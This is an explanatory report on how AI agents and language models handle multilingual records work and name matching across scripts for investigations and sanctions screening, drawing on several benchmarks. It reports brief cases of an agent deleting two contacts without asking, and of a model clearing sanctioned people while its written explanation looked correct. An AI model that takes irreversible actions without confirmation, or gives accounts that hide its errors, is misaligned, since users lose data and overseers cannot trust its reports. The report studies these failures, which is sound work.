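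Nguyen and colleagues found much the same in customer service. They had a model judge classify GPT-5-mini's mistakes, and the most common were leaving out a required action, breaking a written rule, and misreading the task or what the customer wanted. With everything translated, the two most common types each occurred about 6 times per 100 agent turns. Wrong tool inputs occurred less than once per 100 turns, though that was almost three times the rate in English. Foreign-language tool descriptions therefore cause some trouble, but most of the difficulty is in following a procedure through to the end.

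The mistakes were often serious. In English, 38% of GPT-5-mini's conversations contained a critical error, meaning one that departs from what the customer wanted or can't be corrected. In the fully translated tasks, the rate rose to between 42% and 52%, and was highest in Thai.

An agent can fail a task by skipping a step as simple as setting a filter. For *LoWAgent*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six websites, including a shop, a railway booking site and a government portal, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. In one pair of shopping runs they describe, the agent had to stay within a price limit. In English it set the price filter and chose a valid item. In Bengali it found the right products but never set the filter, and it picked an item that broke the limit. An agent searching a procurement database could make the same mistake by not setting a date range, and return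 a real contract from outside the relevant period.

Very few failures look like language problems in the logs. Kuang and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash to label 1,600 failed booking and delivery runs in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Wrong or incomplete results were the most common main error in every language. The English and Chinese runs failed in similar ways, while the failed Thai and Tamil runs involved more tool misuse and more unproductive loops. Explicit language errors, such as entering a value in the wrong language, were the main cause of only 3% to 5% of each agent's failures. An English-speaking reviewer who looks for garbled text or mistranslated words will miss most of what goes wrong.

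One of the clearest examples in OmnilingualGAIA2 comes from grammar. The user asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US", but the phone contains two American contacts. In English, Claude noticed the mismatch in all three runs and asked which one the user meant. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, which have no articles and don't require a plural, the phrase can refer to one contact or several. Claude deleted both contacts in all three runs in each of these languages.

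Malay and Vietnamese also often don't mark whether a noun is singular or plural. A Chinese filing that reports a transfer of equipment to a 子公司 could mean one subsidiary or several, and so could the Malay *anak syarikat* or the Vietnamese *công ty con*. The agent has to choose between singular and plural when it writes its report in English. "The subsidiary" may sound more definite than the filing, and the agent may then link the transfer to the only subsidiary it knows about. Someone who can read the original should check such phrases whenever the case depends on who received something.

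### Searches that come back empty

Caciolai and colleagues looked more closely at why agents did worst in languages that don't use Latin letters. They had another Claude model sort Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Mandarin, Hindi and Japanese. In 88 of 939 tasks, the agent failed because of a difference in script. Most often, it searched for a name or other term in one script when the tool required another. In many of these cases, Claude had mentioned both forms in its reasoning but searched for only one.

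The team estimates that this lowers Claude's pass@3 by about 2 points, roughly half of the difference between these languages and Spanish or Indonesian. They expect real tools and data to be at least as inconsistent, which is another reason to tell the agent to search for every form of a name.

In BabelArena's shopping tasks, the agent searches a translated catalogue that ranks products by the words they share with the query. Depending on the agent, 6% to 17% of product searches returned nothing in English, compared with 54% to 69% in the low-resource languages. Qwen3.8-Max began one Telugu task with English search phrases, got no results and kept searching. It eventually chose the same four products as in the English run, but it needed 201 tool calls instead of 25, and 126 of its 158 searches returned nothing.

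The benchmark counts the Telugu run as a success, so its score doesn't reflect the difficulty the agent had. With a limit of 50 or 100 calls, the same agent would probably have failed. An organisation that bases its call limit on English cases may therefore cut off searches in other languages before the agent finds anything. Low-resource languages are the extreme case, and Kuang and colleagues don't report separate search figures for Malay or Vietnamese.

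Higher token use can make runs in other languages more expensive even when the number of steps stays the same. On the booking and delivery tasks, runs in the medium-resource languages used between 0.96 and 1.45 times as many input tokens as in English, depending on the agent. Runs in the low-resource languages used 1.7 to 2.1 times as many, with about the same number of turns. For Malay and Vietnamese, the extra cost is likely to be noticeable but not a reason to avoid the original documents.

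Reaching the token limit can do more harm than the price. Caciolai and colleagues first limited the open-weight agents to 131,000 tokens, counting everything they read and wrote. Up to 20% of Mandarin runs, 34% of Japanese runs and 44% of Hindi runs hit that limit. The team re-scored the runs that failed for this reason with a larger limit, so the published scores don't reflect those failures. An investigator who loads a long Chinese file into an agent with a fixed limit has no such protection unless the software reports that it cut something off.

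### Whether a better model solves it

A larger model does better in every language but doesn't necessarily narrow the gap with English. Caciolai and colleagues tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on single attempts. Average success across all eleven languages rose from 10.5% for the weakest model to 20.0% for the largest, while the gap with English grew from 8.1 to 12.7 points.

The result is a little more encouraging when measured as a proportion. The largest model succeeded about 60% as often in the other languages as in English, and the weakest about 54% as often. But in Mandarin, the largest model succeeded only half as often as in English (16% against 32%). These scores are low, and they come from a single family of models, so other families could behave differently.

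More reasoning also had limited effects. The team reran Claude Opus 4.7 in Italian, Japanese and Turkish at two of its highest reasoning settings. The higher setting reduced the average gap with English in pass@3 from 9.2 points to 7.8. Claude caught up with its English results on the adaptability tasks but was still more than 12 points behind on execution.

Newer models don't necessarily lose less either. In LoWAgent, GPT-6 Luna lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna in three of the four languages. In Urdu, for example, it lost 15.6 points, compared with 9.3 for the older model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is older still, lost between 1.5 and 7.3 points. All three ran with reasoning switched off, so these results are weak evidence of how GPT-6 performs at its best. Gemini's success rate also fell from around 80% to below 20% in every language, including English, when Monjur and colleagues added a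 cookie notice and an advertisement to each site.

An agent's English score is a reasonable first filter. Across the three agents and three service domains that Nguyen and colleagues tested, average success in English predicted average success in each of the other languages, with correlations from 0.90 to 0.96. Consistency in English was a weaker predictor of consistency in other languages, with correlations from 0.49 for Thai to 0.88 for Chinese. Each correlation rests on only nine data points, and there were exceptions. Retail was Qwen3-235B's best domain in English, with 59% of tasks successful, but its worst when everything was in another language, with 25%.

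None of these benchmarks includes the strongest models of late 2026. *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, from the translation company LILT, has somewhat newer results on coding tasks in ten languages. Claude Opus 5 passed 73.7% of the tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash 67.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%. These averages over ten languages don't show how much worse a model performs outside English, and success at coding is only weak evidence of how well a model reads company records.

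Developers release most major models with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Caciolai and colleagues found no multilingual results in the card for GPT-5.4, and they say that developers who do test other languages mostly use single questions about general knowledge. An agent that scores well on translated quiz questions may still skip filters or stop early, so an organisation choosing an agent should check whether the system card for the exact model reports results on agent tasks in the languages it needs.

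### From errands to investigations

The search tasks in OmnilingualGAIA2 are the closest to records work, because the agent has to find entries that meet a condition and report an answer. They are also the easiest, but Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 47% in all three attempts in Mandarin and 50% in Indonesian, compared with 68% in English. The records were short and tidy, and everything the agent needed was on one simulated phone, so a real case should be harder.

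In another respect, the benchmarks may be too pessimistic for an English-speaking investigator, because they translate the request as well as the records. The two American contacts, for instance, caused trouble because the request lost its singular form in translation. That mistake should be less likely with an English request, though the evidence can still contain the same ambiguity. These tests can't show which of the two effects is larger.

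Investigations also involve fewer actions that change something than a phone assistant's tasks do. An investigating agent can open the same file twice without harming anyone, but a phone assistant fails its task if it sends an extra email. The steps that resemble a phone assistant's tasks come near the end of an investigation, when the agent adds a company to a watchlist, drafts a referral or alerts a bank. It makes sense to require a person's approval for these steps, especially since Claude deleted contacts when it should have asked first.

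Customer-service tasks resemble compliance work in that both depend on written rules. A service agent has to apply an airline's refund policy to a booking, and a sanctions analyst has to apply the US rule that blocks a company if sanctioned people together own 50% or more of it. To apply that rule using Vietnamese filings, an AI agent has to find every owner, check whether each is sanctioned, and add up the sanctioned owners' shares. Leaving out one owner is the kind of omission that Nguyen and colleagues saw most often, and it could lead the agent to clear a company that the rule blocks.

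Errands differ from investigations mainly in having little uncertainty about the truth. Almost every task has a correct outcome that the benchmark's designers know in advance, but an investigation may have to end without an answer because the records are inconclusive. The ambiguity tasks come closest to this, because the agent has to notice that it shouldn't go ahead, and they were the hardest kind for every agent. Claude's pass@3 on them fell from 72% in English to 56% in Mandarin, and GPT-5.4's from 41% to 30%. If an agent with this weakness finds two companies with the same name in a Chinese registry, it may well pick one and carry on.

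Most of these tests also use one foreign language at a time, while a single case can involve several. The PolyWorkBench benchmark comes closer to such cases. Slator, a trade publication on the language industry, reports that it covers ten languages, including Chinese and Vietnamese, and that 88% of its tasks involve three or more. Leading agents did substantially worse on these multilingual tasks, even when they were strong on long tasks in a single language. But the benchmark's 67 tasks are too few to give a dependable score for any particular combination of languages.

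## Searching for a name that has several spellings

Many cases begin with a name on a sanctions list or a contract, and the agent has to find the same person or company in other records. In the first stage, called candidate search or, in the technical literature, blocking, the agent picks out the few records worth comparing with the name. In the second stage, it compares each record closely and decides whether it refers to the same person or company. Spelling matters most in the first stage because a record missed there is never compared closely.

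OpenSanctions, which runs an open database of sanctioned people and companies, once tried to choose one correct form for every name. It gave up because people and companies often have several equally valid names (OpenSanctions, *More than a Technical Problem*, 2025). Sanctions screening can't always rely on a birth date or ID number instead, because sometimes only a name and perhaps a country are available.

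### Personal names

Pinyin, the standard way to write Mandarin in Latin letters, reduces thousands of characters to 375 syllables, according to Yang, in *Not My Name*. Passports and most databases also leave out its tone marks, but different names can look identical even with them. In Pinyin.info's *Most common baby names in China, 2020*, three names in the boys' top ten, 奕辰, 亦辰 and 亦宸, are all written Yìchén. As Complexity Science Hub's *About Not My Gender* points out, pinyin also hides whether many names are a man's or a woman's, so an investigator often can't use gender to tell two people apart.

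One Chinese name can also have several Latin spellings. The surname 陈 is Chen in pinyin, usually Chan in Hong Kong, where most people speak Cantonese, and often Tan in Malaysia and Singapore, where many families came from Hokkien- or Teochew-speaking areas. But Tan is also the pinyin for a different surname, 谭. The surname Lü can appear as Lu, Lv or Lyu. Pinyin has been the standard in China since 1958, but people who became known abroad under an older spelling often kept it. Complexity Science Hub gives the example of the physicist Chen-Ning Yang (杨振宁), whose name in pinyin is Yang Zhenning. "Chen" is part of his given name, so an agent that treats it as the surname will look for the wrong person.

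Chinese characters vary too. Mainland records have the simplified 陈, while those from Hong Kong and Taiwan have the traditional 陳. Software can convert most characters, but the simplified 钟 corresponds to both 鐘 ("bell") and 鍾, the usual surname. It's safest to search for both traditional forms.

In Malay names, *bin* ("son of") or *binti* ("daughter of") joins the given name to the father's. Ahmad bin Ismail's son Razak is named Razak bin Ahmad. Databases that require a surname may file Ahmad under Ismail, his father's name. Records also shorten *bin* and *binti* to "b." and "bt.", or drop them. Muhammad can appear as Mohamad, Mohamed, Mohd, Muhd or Md. Titles such as Datuk, Haji and Tan Sri appear in some records and not others, and the "Tan" in Tan Sri is spelled the same as the Chinese surname.

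*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example based on customer screening at TikTok Pay, a payments service. The customer is Siti Aishah binti Hamid. The watchlist has an Aishah Hamid, also known as Siti Hamid, with the same nationality, birth month and birth year. The agent leans towards a match but has only moderate confidence, partly because Siti can be either a title or part of a name. It asks a human expert, who confirms the match.

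In Vietnamese, dropping the diacritics merges distinct names. Dũng, usually a man's name, and Dung, usually a woman's, both become Dung. There seems to be no figure for how often this happens with people's names, but *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, gives one for places. Without diacritics, 17.5% of the country's old wards share their name with a ward whose full spelling is different. Some names, such as Hòa (or Hoà), also have two correct spellings because conventions differ on where the tone mark goes. Standard text normalisation doesn't unify them, so an exact search for one form misses the other.

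A Vietnamese surname also narrows a search much less than an English one. Estimates of the share of Vietnamese people called Nguyễn range from about 30% to 40%. Foreign records often move the surname to the end, so Nguyễn Văn An may become An Van Nguyen. Software that always treats the last word as the surname will wrongly identify An as the surname in the original version.

### Company names

Companies in mainland China register their official name only in Chinese, according to *Navigating Risks in Company Names in China-Related Transactions*, an article by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. They choose their own foreign names, and China Justice Observer warns that the legal name is usually hard to find from the foreign one. The English name on a contract may be a translation, a romanisation, a mixture of the two, or a trade name with no visible connection to the Chinese name.

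Sayari, a company that sells corporate data, explains the parts of a Chinese company name using 丹东鸿祥实业发展有限公司, which the United States sanctioned in 2016 for supporting North Korea's weapons programme. The name starts with the city, Dandong (丹东), and then gives the distinctive part, Hongxiang (鸿祥). The rest describes the business (实业发展, "industrial development") and the legal form (有限公司, "limited company"). The sanctions list gives the name as Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development Co Ltd, but a customs clerk could reasonably write "Hong Xiang Enterprise" and leave out the city. An agent should search for every spelling of 鸿祥 and treat the other parts as supporting evidence.

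Legal forms also complicate searches in other languages. OpenSanctions mentions a Russian company that appears on the US list as "LIMITED LIABILITY COMPANY PROMLOGISTIKA", with the legal form translated and the rest romanised. A Malaysian *Sdn Bhd* or a Vietnamese *công ty TNHH* may appear as "Co., Ltd" on an English invoice. If an agent gives these words the same weight as the distinctive part of the name, it will find many companies that match only in legal form.

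Screening Chinese companies by a single English name can greatly increase the risk of missing a match, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Conducting Effective Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Diligence on Non-Latin-Based Entities* (2023). It is safest to search by the unified social credit code, a registration number printed on a Chinese company's business licence, because it stays the same however someone spells the name.

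### How candidate search works

Comparing every pair of records closely would take too long. The sanctions study described below has 12,200 customers and 7,103 list entries, which makes nearly 87 million pairs. Candidate search uses faster methods to reduce the number of pairs that need close comparison.

One way to compare spellings is edit distance, the number of letters you have to add, remove or replace to turn one name into another. It handles typing errors well, but Chen is only one letter away from Cheng, a different surname, and three away from Tan, which may be the same surname as Chen.

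Token overlap compares whole words regardless of order, so "An Van Nguyen" and "Nguyen Van An" match perfectly. It works poorly when a space is missing, as in "Kirtan Singh" and "SinghKirtan", an example from *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026). It also has to give common words less weight, or any two people named Nguyen will partly match.

Phonetic codes group names that sound alike. Soundex, one of the oldest, keeps the first letter and turns the consonants after it into digits. Chen and Chan both become C500, so a search by code for one also finds the other. But Xu and its older spelling Hsu become X000 and H200, so the search won't connect them. Chourasia and colleagues note that Soundex and the similar Metaphone are designed around English pronunciation.

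The fourth method uses embeddings, as multilingual document search does. An embedding model can match 陈 with Chen directly, whereas the other methods first need both names in the same script. Automatic romanisation is a weak substitute for embeddings because people don't spell their names by rule. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five automatic schemes on names in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The schemes produced the Latin spelling people use for only 0.8% to 4.5% of the names.

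Qi, Li and Guo (2026) compared some of these methods in *Better Retrieval, Limited Clustering Gains*, using 3,633 company names from ten countries and territories, including China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The names came from an international register of company identifiers, which showed that 882 pairs of them belonged to the same company. Every method could propose the same number of candidates. Matching names by the short runs of characters they shared found 23% of the pairs, and matching them by embeddings found 43%. The two methods together found 54%, which rose to 77% after the team trained the embedding model on pairs of names from the same organisation.

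Even the best combination missed almost a quarter of the pairs. In the next stage, the existing matching model rejected 202 of the 208 newly found pairs, which erased most of the improvement. An organisation that installs a better search should check that its matching software accepts the additional pairs.

Some connections between companies don't show up in their names. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, studied parent companies and subsidiaries in US government purchasing records, such as HEICO Corp and its subsidiary Blue Aerospace LLC. When the two names shared no distinctive word, seven search methods combined, including phonetic codes and embeddings, passed only 6.8% of the links on to the matching stage. An agent can't find such links by trying more spellings and has to look up who owns the company.

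Reviewers see only the possible matches that the search returns. At TikTok Pay, for example, a retrieval system searches the watchlists, and an agent or a human expert judges the possible matches it finds. He and colleagues report that the human experts caught 100% of the true matches, meaning all 156 among the cases the retrieval system had passed on. The figures don't include any listed customer the system may have missed.

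### A sanctions-screening study from start to finish

The clearest measurement of both stages comes from *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026). Huyut works for a Turkish bank and wanted to know whether AI models could take over the first check of sanctions alerts. Normally, an analyst compares the customer's name and date of birth with the sanctions list and sends any alerts they can't clear to an investigator. Turkish rules make it hard to send customer data abroad, so Huyut tested open-weight models that a bank can run itself. Huyut preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and tests before running any model on the study data.

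The 7,103 list entries are people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. All 12,200 customers are synthetic, and 1,200 of them represent listed people, 200 for each of six ways of writing a name. Half of these 1,200 have a date of birth that agrees with the list. The other half were meant to have a small discrepancy that the bank's policy is to ignore, such as a swapped day and month. Of the 11,000 innocent customers, some share a listed person's name but not the date of birth, some share the date but have a different, similar-looking surname, and the rest are a general population.

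The first step was to search for candidate matches. A fuzzy matcher scored the word overlap between names from 0 to 100, allowing for small spelling differences, and raised an alert at 85 or more. A second version added an embedding search, which also covered names recorded in other scripts on the lists. The table shows the percentage of listed people for whom the search raised an alert on the right entry.

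| How the customer's name was written | Fuzzy matching | With embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as on the list | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| As a listed alias | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Different word order or a dropped part | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With typing errors | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69.0 | 74.0 |
| All 1,200 | 93.1 | 94.9 |

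The weakest category covers spelling changes such as Abd al-Rahman to Abdurrahman. The changed spellings are ordinary and correct in Turkey, not attempts at disguise. The average of about 95% hides this weakness, and a bank that tested its screening system only on exact names and typing errors would see almost no misses.

Embeddings helped more with the Cyrillic names, closing over half of the gap, perhaps because the lists often include the original Cyrillic. But they also raised alerts from 5,823 to 7,383 while finding just 22 more listed people, or roughly 70 extra alerts for each additional person.

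In the second stage, three models judged each alert under a written policy. They could clear an alert only if an incompatible date of birth or a different name clearly showed that the customer was someone else. They had to treat spelling variants, reordered words and small date discrepancies as compatible. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared an alert only if the dates conflicted. These are the results for the fuzzy matcher's alerts.

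| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared | The same, without 21 faulty cases | Innocent customers sent to an investigator, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send on every alert | 0% | 0% | 135.5 |
| Date rule | 1.8% | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.9% | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6 |

The models saved a lot of work. Gemma sent on only 7 of the 1,653 innocent customers with an alert, while the date rule sent on 298. A model can clear someone who has the listed person's date of birth but a different surname, which the rule cannot do.

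All three models passed Huyut's safety test, but the test data contained an error. Huyut had decided in advance that a model would pass if it was clearly no more than 2 percentage points worse than the rule at catching listed people. The rule should have caught all of them, because none was supposed to have a conflicting birth date, but it missed some. Huyut traced the misses to the program that created the customers. When changing one digit of the birth day gave an impossible or unusually high number, the program replaced it with 18. If the real day was the 28th or later, this created a genuine conflict rather than a small discrepancy.

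This error affected 21 of the 1,200 listed people. Without them, the date rule misses nobody and the models miss 1.6% to 2.2%. Allowing for chance, the models' true miss rates could exceed the rule's by as much as 2.5 to 3.2 points, so no model passes. The models had seemed as safe as the rule partly because they escalated faulty cases that the policy told them to clear. The pilot contained two such cases, and Huyut would have found the error by looking into the rule's unexpected misses there.

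The remaining mistakes differed by model. DeepSeek usually treated a small date discrepancy as a conflict, and Gemma often mistook reordered or mistyped names for different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen assessed the name and date correctly but still cleared the person, so a reviewer who read only its explanation would have found nothing wrong. Huyut suggests using an ordinary rule to compare dates and having people check the alerts the model clears, but didn't test that combination.

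Of 100 listed people with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, a search that includes embeddings sends about 74 to review and misses about 26. If a model then wrongly clears about 2% of those 74, it misses one or two more, and the system catches roughly 72 or 73 overall.

The 2% is an average over all six ways of writing a name, and Huyut doesn't report it separately for these spellings. It could well be higher for them, since Gemma had trouble with name variants. But the model would have to wrongly clear about 35% of the people who reach it to miss as many as the search does, so a bank with these customers would gain more from better candidate search than from a better model.

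The 74% is uncertain because it comes from 200 names, which gives a margin of error of about six points, and because Huyut generated the variants by rule instead of taking them from real customers. The models were fairly small and ran with reasoning switched off. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes in the second stage, but they couldn't recover anyone the search had already missed.

### Chinese, Malay and Vietnamese names

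Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for Chinese, Malay or Vietnamese names. Qi and colleagues include Chinese companies but don't report results by language. The Malay example comes from He and colleagues, who give no separate score for Malay names. The Vietnamese figure from *ViAdminShift* is about places.

*Scholar Name Disambiguation with Search-enhanced LLM Across Language* (Zhao and Chen, 2024) provides the closest evidence for Chinese people. Zhao and Chen had models look for Chinese researchers online. Given a name in pinyin and an institution in English, GPT-4o found 40% to 49% of them, depending on the search engine. Translating the institution into Chinese raised this to between 57% and 61%. When the system first worked out the researcher's name in Chinese characters and searched for that, it found 89% to 96%.

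GPT-4o is now an old model, and researchers are easier to find online than the owners of a shell company. Still, having the characters helps very much. Working out the characters from other clues is risky, though. Even with the person's email address and the best of the three search engines, about a fifth of the Chinese names that GPT-4o proposed were wrong. This is another reason to take the characters from a document where possible.

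Applying the formula for Huyut's fuzzy matcher to a few invented names gives some idea of how it would perform. The matcher raises an alert at a score of 85.

| Name on the list | Name in the record | Same person? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aishah Hamid | Siti Aishah binti Hamid | Could be | 100 |
| Nguyen Van An | An Van Nguyen | Could be | 100 |
| Nguyen Van An | Nguyen Van Anh | No, a different given name | 96 |
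| Muhammad Razak | Mohd Razak | Could be | 75 |
| Li Xiaoming | Li Xiao Ming | Could be | 61 |
| Chen Weiming | Tan Wei Ming | Could be, if the surname is 陈 | 42 |

The matcher can handle dropped and reordered words, but it misses a match when only one version of a Chinese given name contains a space. It would also raise an alert for An and Anh, which are different names. These examples can't be used to estimate a miss rate, because real lists often include several aliases and an embedding search might catch some of the pairs that score too low.

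Lowering the threshold to 60 would catch Mohd Razak and Li Xiao Ming. It would also match pairs such as Nguyen Van An and Nguyen Thi An (82), who are almost certainly a man and a woman, and Nguyen is so common that there would soon be too many alerts. It is better to adjust names according to each language's conventions before comparing them. For Chinese, that means ignoring spaces within given names and searching for each regional spelling of the surname. For Malay, it means treating Mohd and Muhammad as the same name and ignoring titles.

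## Deciding whether two records are the same person or company

After the search produces candidates, the agent has to compare each one with the original record and decide whether they match. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of this decision. It contains 755,540 pairs of real records from 293 sources, including sanctions lists, company registries and lists of politicians. Full-time analysts at OpenSanctions compared records side by side and checked outside sources in doubtful cases. All the pairs came from a candidate search, so even records of different people tend to share a name, a nationality or a sanctions programme.

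One pair of records describes two men named Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national identity numbers, their fathers have different names, and one lives in Lahore and the other in Attock. OpenSanctions' own matching software still gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1. Smith and colleagues call this software rule-based. It combines 18 features, such as the similarity of names, dates and identity numbers.

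Smith and colleagues compared the software with nine language models. The table shows three of the results, scaled to 10,000 pairs and rounded.

| | OpenSanctions' matcher | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same, judged the same | 7,660 | 7,620 | 7,080 |
| Different, judged the same (false merge) | 1,410 | 90 | 60 |
| Same, judged different (missed match) | 40 | 70 | 610 |
| Different, judged different | 880 | 2,220 | 2,250 |
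| Precision | 84.5% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Recall | 99.4% | 99.1% | 92.1% |
| F1 | 91.3% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, which for the matcher is 7,660 out of 9,070. Recall is the share of true matches that the method finds, here 7,660 out of about 7,700. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high.

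The matcher misses almost no true matches, but it judged 62% of the pairs that were really different to be the same. OpenSanctions sets its threshold low on purpose, because its analysts would rather reject a false match than never see a true one. The models merge records much less often, but they miss matches when the two records use different scripts. They also give too much weight to small discrepancies, such as a date or identity number that is off by one, as DeepSeek did with birth dates in Huyut's study.

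Part of the models' caution may come from their instructions, which told them to look for contradictions. The instructions also told them to answer "same" unless they found proof of a difference. That rule suits a screening team that wants to see every possible match, but it is dangerous in an investigation. Two records that contain only the name Nguyen Van An don't contradict each other, so a model following the rule would treat them as the same person.

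### Why 99% can still mean many false accusations

True matches make up about 77% of the benchmark's pairs, a far higher share than in most investigations, so a program that always answered "same" would reach an F1 of 87%. A third of the pairs are matches that the database created automatically. When an analyst merges two records of a politician, for example, the database also merges the linked records of the offices that person held. If GPT-4o and the matcher got all of these automatic pairs right, GPT-4o's F1 on the remaining pairs would be about 98% and the matcher's about 86%.

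Suppose instead that an agent has 1,000 candidates and only 10 are true matches. GPT-4o wrongly merged about 4% of the pairs that were different. At that rate, the agent would find all or nearly all of the 10 true matches but also wrongly merge about 39 of the other 990 candidates. Only about one in five of its reported matches would be correct, compared with 98.8% on the benchmark. The real figure depends on how closely the candidates resemble the target, but an investigator should expect precision to fall as true matches become rarer.

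The newest model tested, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored slightly below the best one, at between 98.5% and 98.8%, but it was tested on only 800 pairs, so the difference could be chance. Most of the sources are public, so the models may have seen some of the records in training. Better models have since been released, and they may well score higher.

### What the score leaves open about other languages

A high overall score is weak evidence that a system can match records across scripts, because few of the pairs require it. About 94% of the entity names are in Latin letters, about 5% are in Cyrillic, and only 0.40% are in Chinese, Japanese or Korean script. In 3.83% of the pairs, one record uses Latin letters and the other doesn't. Smith and colleagues give no separate score for these pairs.

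GPT-4o judged 98.38% of all pairs correctly, but it could still have a high error rate on cross-script pairs. In a set of 10,000 pairs, about 383 would be cross-script, and GPT-4o would misjudge 162 of the 10,000. If those errors fell evenly across all pairs, about 6 would be in the cross-script group, an error rate of 1.6%. If half of them fell there, the group would have 81 errors, a rate of 21%. The one-half share is an assumption, but Smith and colleagues name differences in script as one of the two main sources of model errors, so a rate well above 1.6% seems likely.

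Even a cross-script score would mostly reflect performance on Cyrillic names. It would also miss many of the difficulties with Malay and Vietnamese names, since both languages normally use Latin letters. Two records that differ only in using "Mohd" or "Muhammad", or in a missing Vietnamese tone mark, count as an ordinary Latin-script pair.

The dataset is public for non-commercial use, so researchers could close part of this gap without collecting new data. It has roughly 29,000 cross-script pairs and about 4,000 records with a name in Chinese, Japanese or Korean script. Separate results for those records would be more useful to someone investigating Chinese companies than a more precise overall F1 score.

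### When changing the script changes the answer

Small models can fail badly when names aren't in Latin letters. In another part of their study, Gopal and colleagues asked models whether two names belonged to the same person. They used 601 people who each had two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, with both names written in Devanagari and in the Latin spellings people actually use. They also tested pairs of different people, who almost always had the same occupation. The models were given only the names, so they had to rely on resemblance or on what they already knew.

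The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B recognised that two names belonged to the same person, in percent.

| How the names were written | Question in Marathi | Question in Hindi | Question in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Devanagari | 8.5 | 16.4 | 28.2 |
| First in Devanagari, second in Latin letters | 29.4 | 45.2 | 61.3 |
| First in Latin letters, second in Devanagari | 35.0 | 52.2 | 66.0 |
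| Both in Latin letters | 35.1 | 41.1 | 56.3 |

Qwen correctly rejected at least 98.6% of pairs of different people in every setting. Its problem was missed matches, which were most common when both names were in Devanagari. Comparing two local records may therefore be riskier for an English-speaking investigator than comparing a local record with an English sanctions list.

Much of the problem was the model's cutoff between yes and no. Before answering, a model gives each possible answer a score, and Gopal and colleagues compared those scores directly. They used 120 people held out for testing and averaged the scores over several versions of each question. With Marathi questions and Devanagari names, a randomly chosen true match scored higher than a randomly chosen false one about 95% of the time, but Qwen required far too high a score to answer yes.

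Gopal and colleagues corrected for this by adding a constant, chosen on separate data, to every score. With Marathi questions, Qwen then accepted 81% of true matches, up from 6%, but it also wrongly merged 5% of the pairs of different people, up from 1%. With English questions, accepted matches rose from 27% to 88% and false merges from zero to 7%.

The correction can't remove the whole gap, because the model also ranked pairs slightly less well in Devanagari than in Latin letters. The same correction wouldn't suit Gemma-2-2b. With Marathi questions and Devanagari names, that model accepted 92% of the true matches but also merged about 75% of the pairs that were different people, so it needed a stricter threshold rather than a looser one. An organisation that runs its own model can adjust the threshold for each script, but it usually can't do so with an agent that returns only a yes or no.

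The problem also occurs outside Devanagari. In Malayalam, which has its own script and belongs to a different language family, Qwen recognised 5% of same-person pairs, compared with 49% when the same people's names were written in Latin letters. Its scores still ranked true matches above false ones about 92% of the time.

A natural remedy is to give the model a romanised name. Gopal and colleagues tried replacing the Devanagari name with an automatic romanisation, and also tried keeping the original with the romanisation beside it in brackets. The results below are for Qwen with English questions. Half the pairs were true matches, so guessing would give 50%.

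| What the model saw | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Devanagari only | 67% |
| Automatic romanisation only | 55–58% |
| Devanagari with an automatic romanisation in brackets | 67–73% |
| The Latin spelling people actually use | 78% |

The ranges cover five romanisation schemes. Replacing the original with a romanisation made results worse, probably because the schemes produce unfamiliar spellings such as "gamdhi" for Gandhi. Adding a romanisation alongside the original helped a little with English questions and hardly at all with Marathi ones. It makes sense to keep the original name and add a Latin spelling from a passport, contract or company website. Automatic pinyin may work better than these schemes for people from mainland China, because pinyin is the official standard there, but this test doesn't cover Chinese.

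The study tested small models, with at most 24 billion parameters, and gave them no dates or addresses. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a leading agent would perform with full records. The test, which runs the same pairs in both scripts to see whether the answers change, is still worth copying.

### Identical names, different people

Two people can have exactly the same name, so even perfect matching across scripts wouldn't prove that two records refer to the same person. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested five models on people from the history of the Mongol world, whose names appear in sources in many languages. The models had to say whether two mentions referred to the same person, and could answer that the evidence was ambiguous. They saw each pair first with only the names, then with short descriptions from historical sources covering details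 such as dates, family, office and place.

Five of the pairs were different people with identical names, such as two people called Oghul Qaimish. Five models judged each pair. From the names alone, they got none of the 25 decisions right. With the descriptions, they got 24 right, and in the remaining case the model answered that the evidence was ambiguous.

The score of zero looks worse than it was because the benchmark counts "ambiguous" as a failure. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash never gave a wrong yes or no on any of the 316 name-only pairs. Whenever they failed on identical names, they had answered "ambiguous", which is the right response when the name is the only evidence. The much smaller Qwen3-8B never answered "ambiguous", and it wrongly merged all five pairs with identical names.

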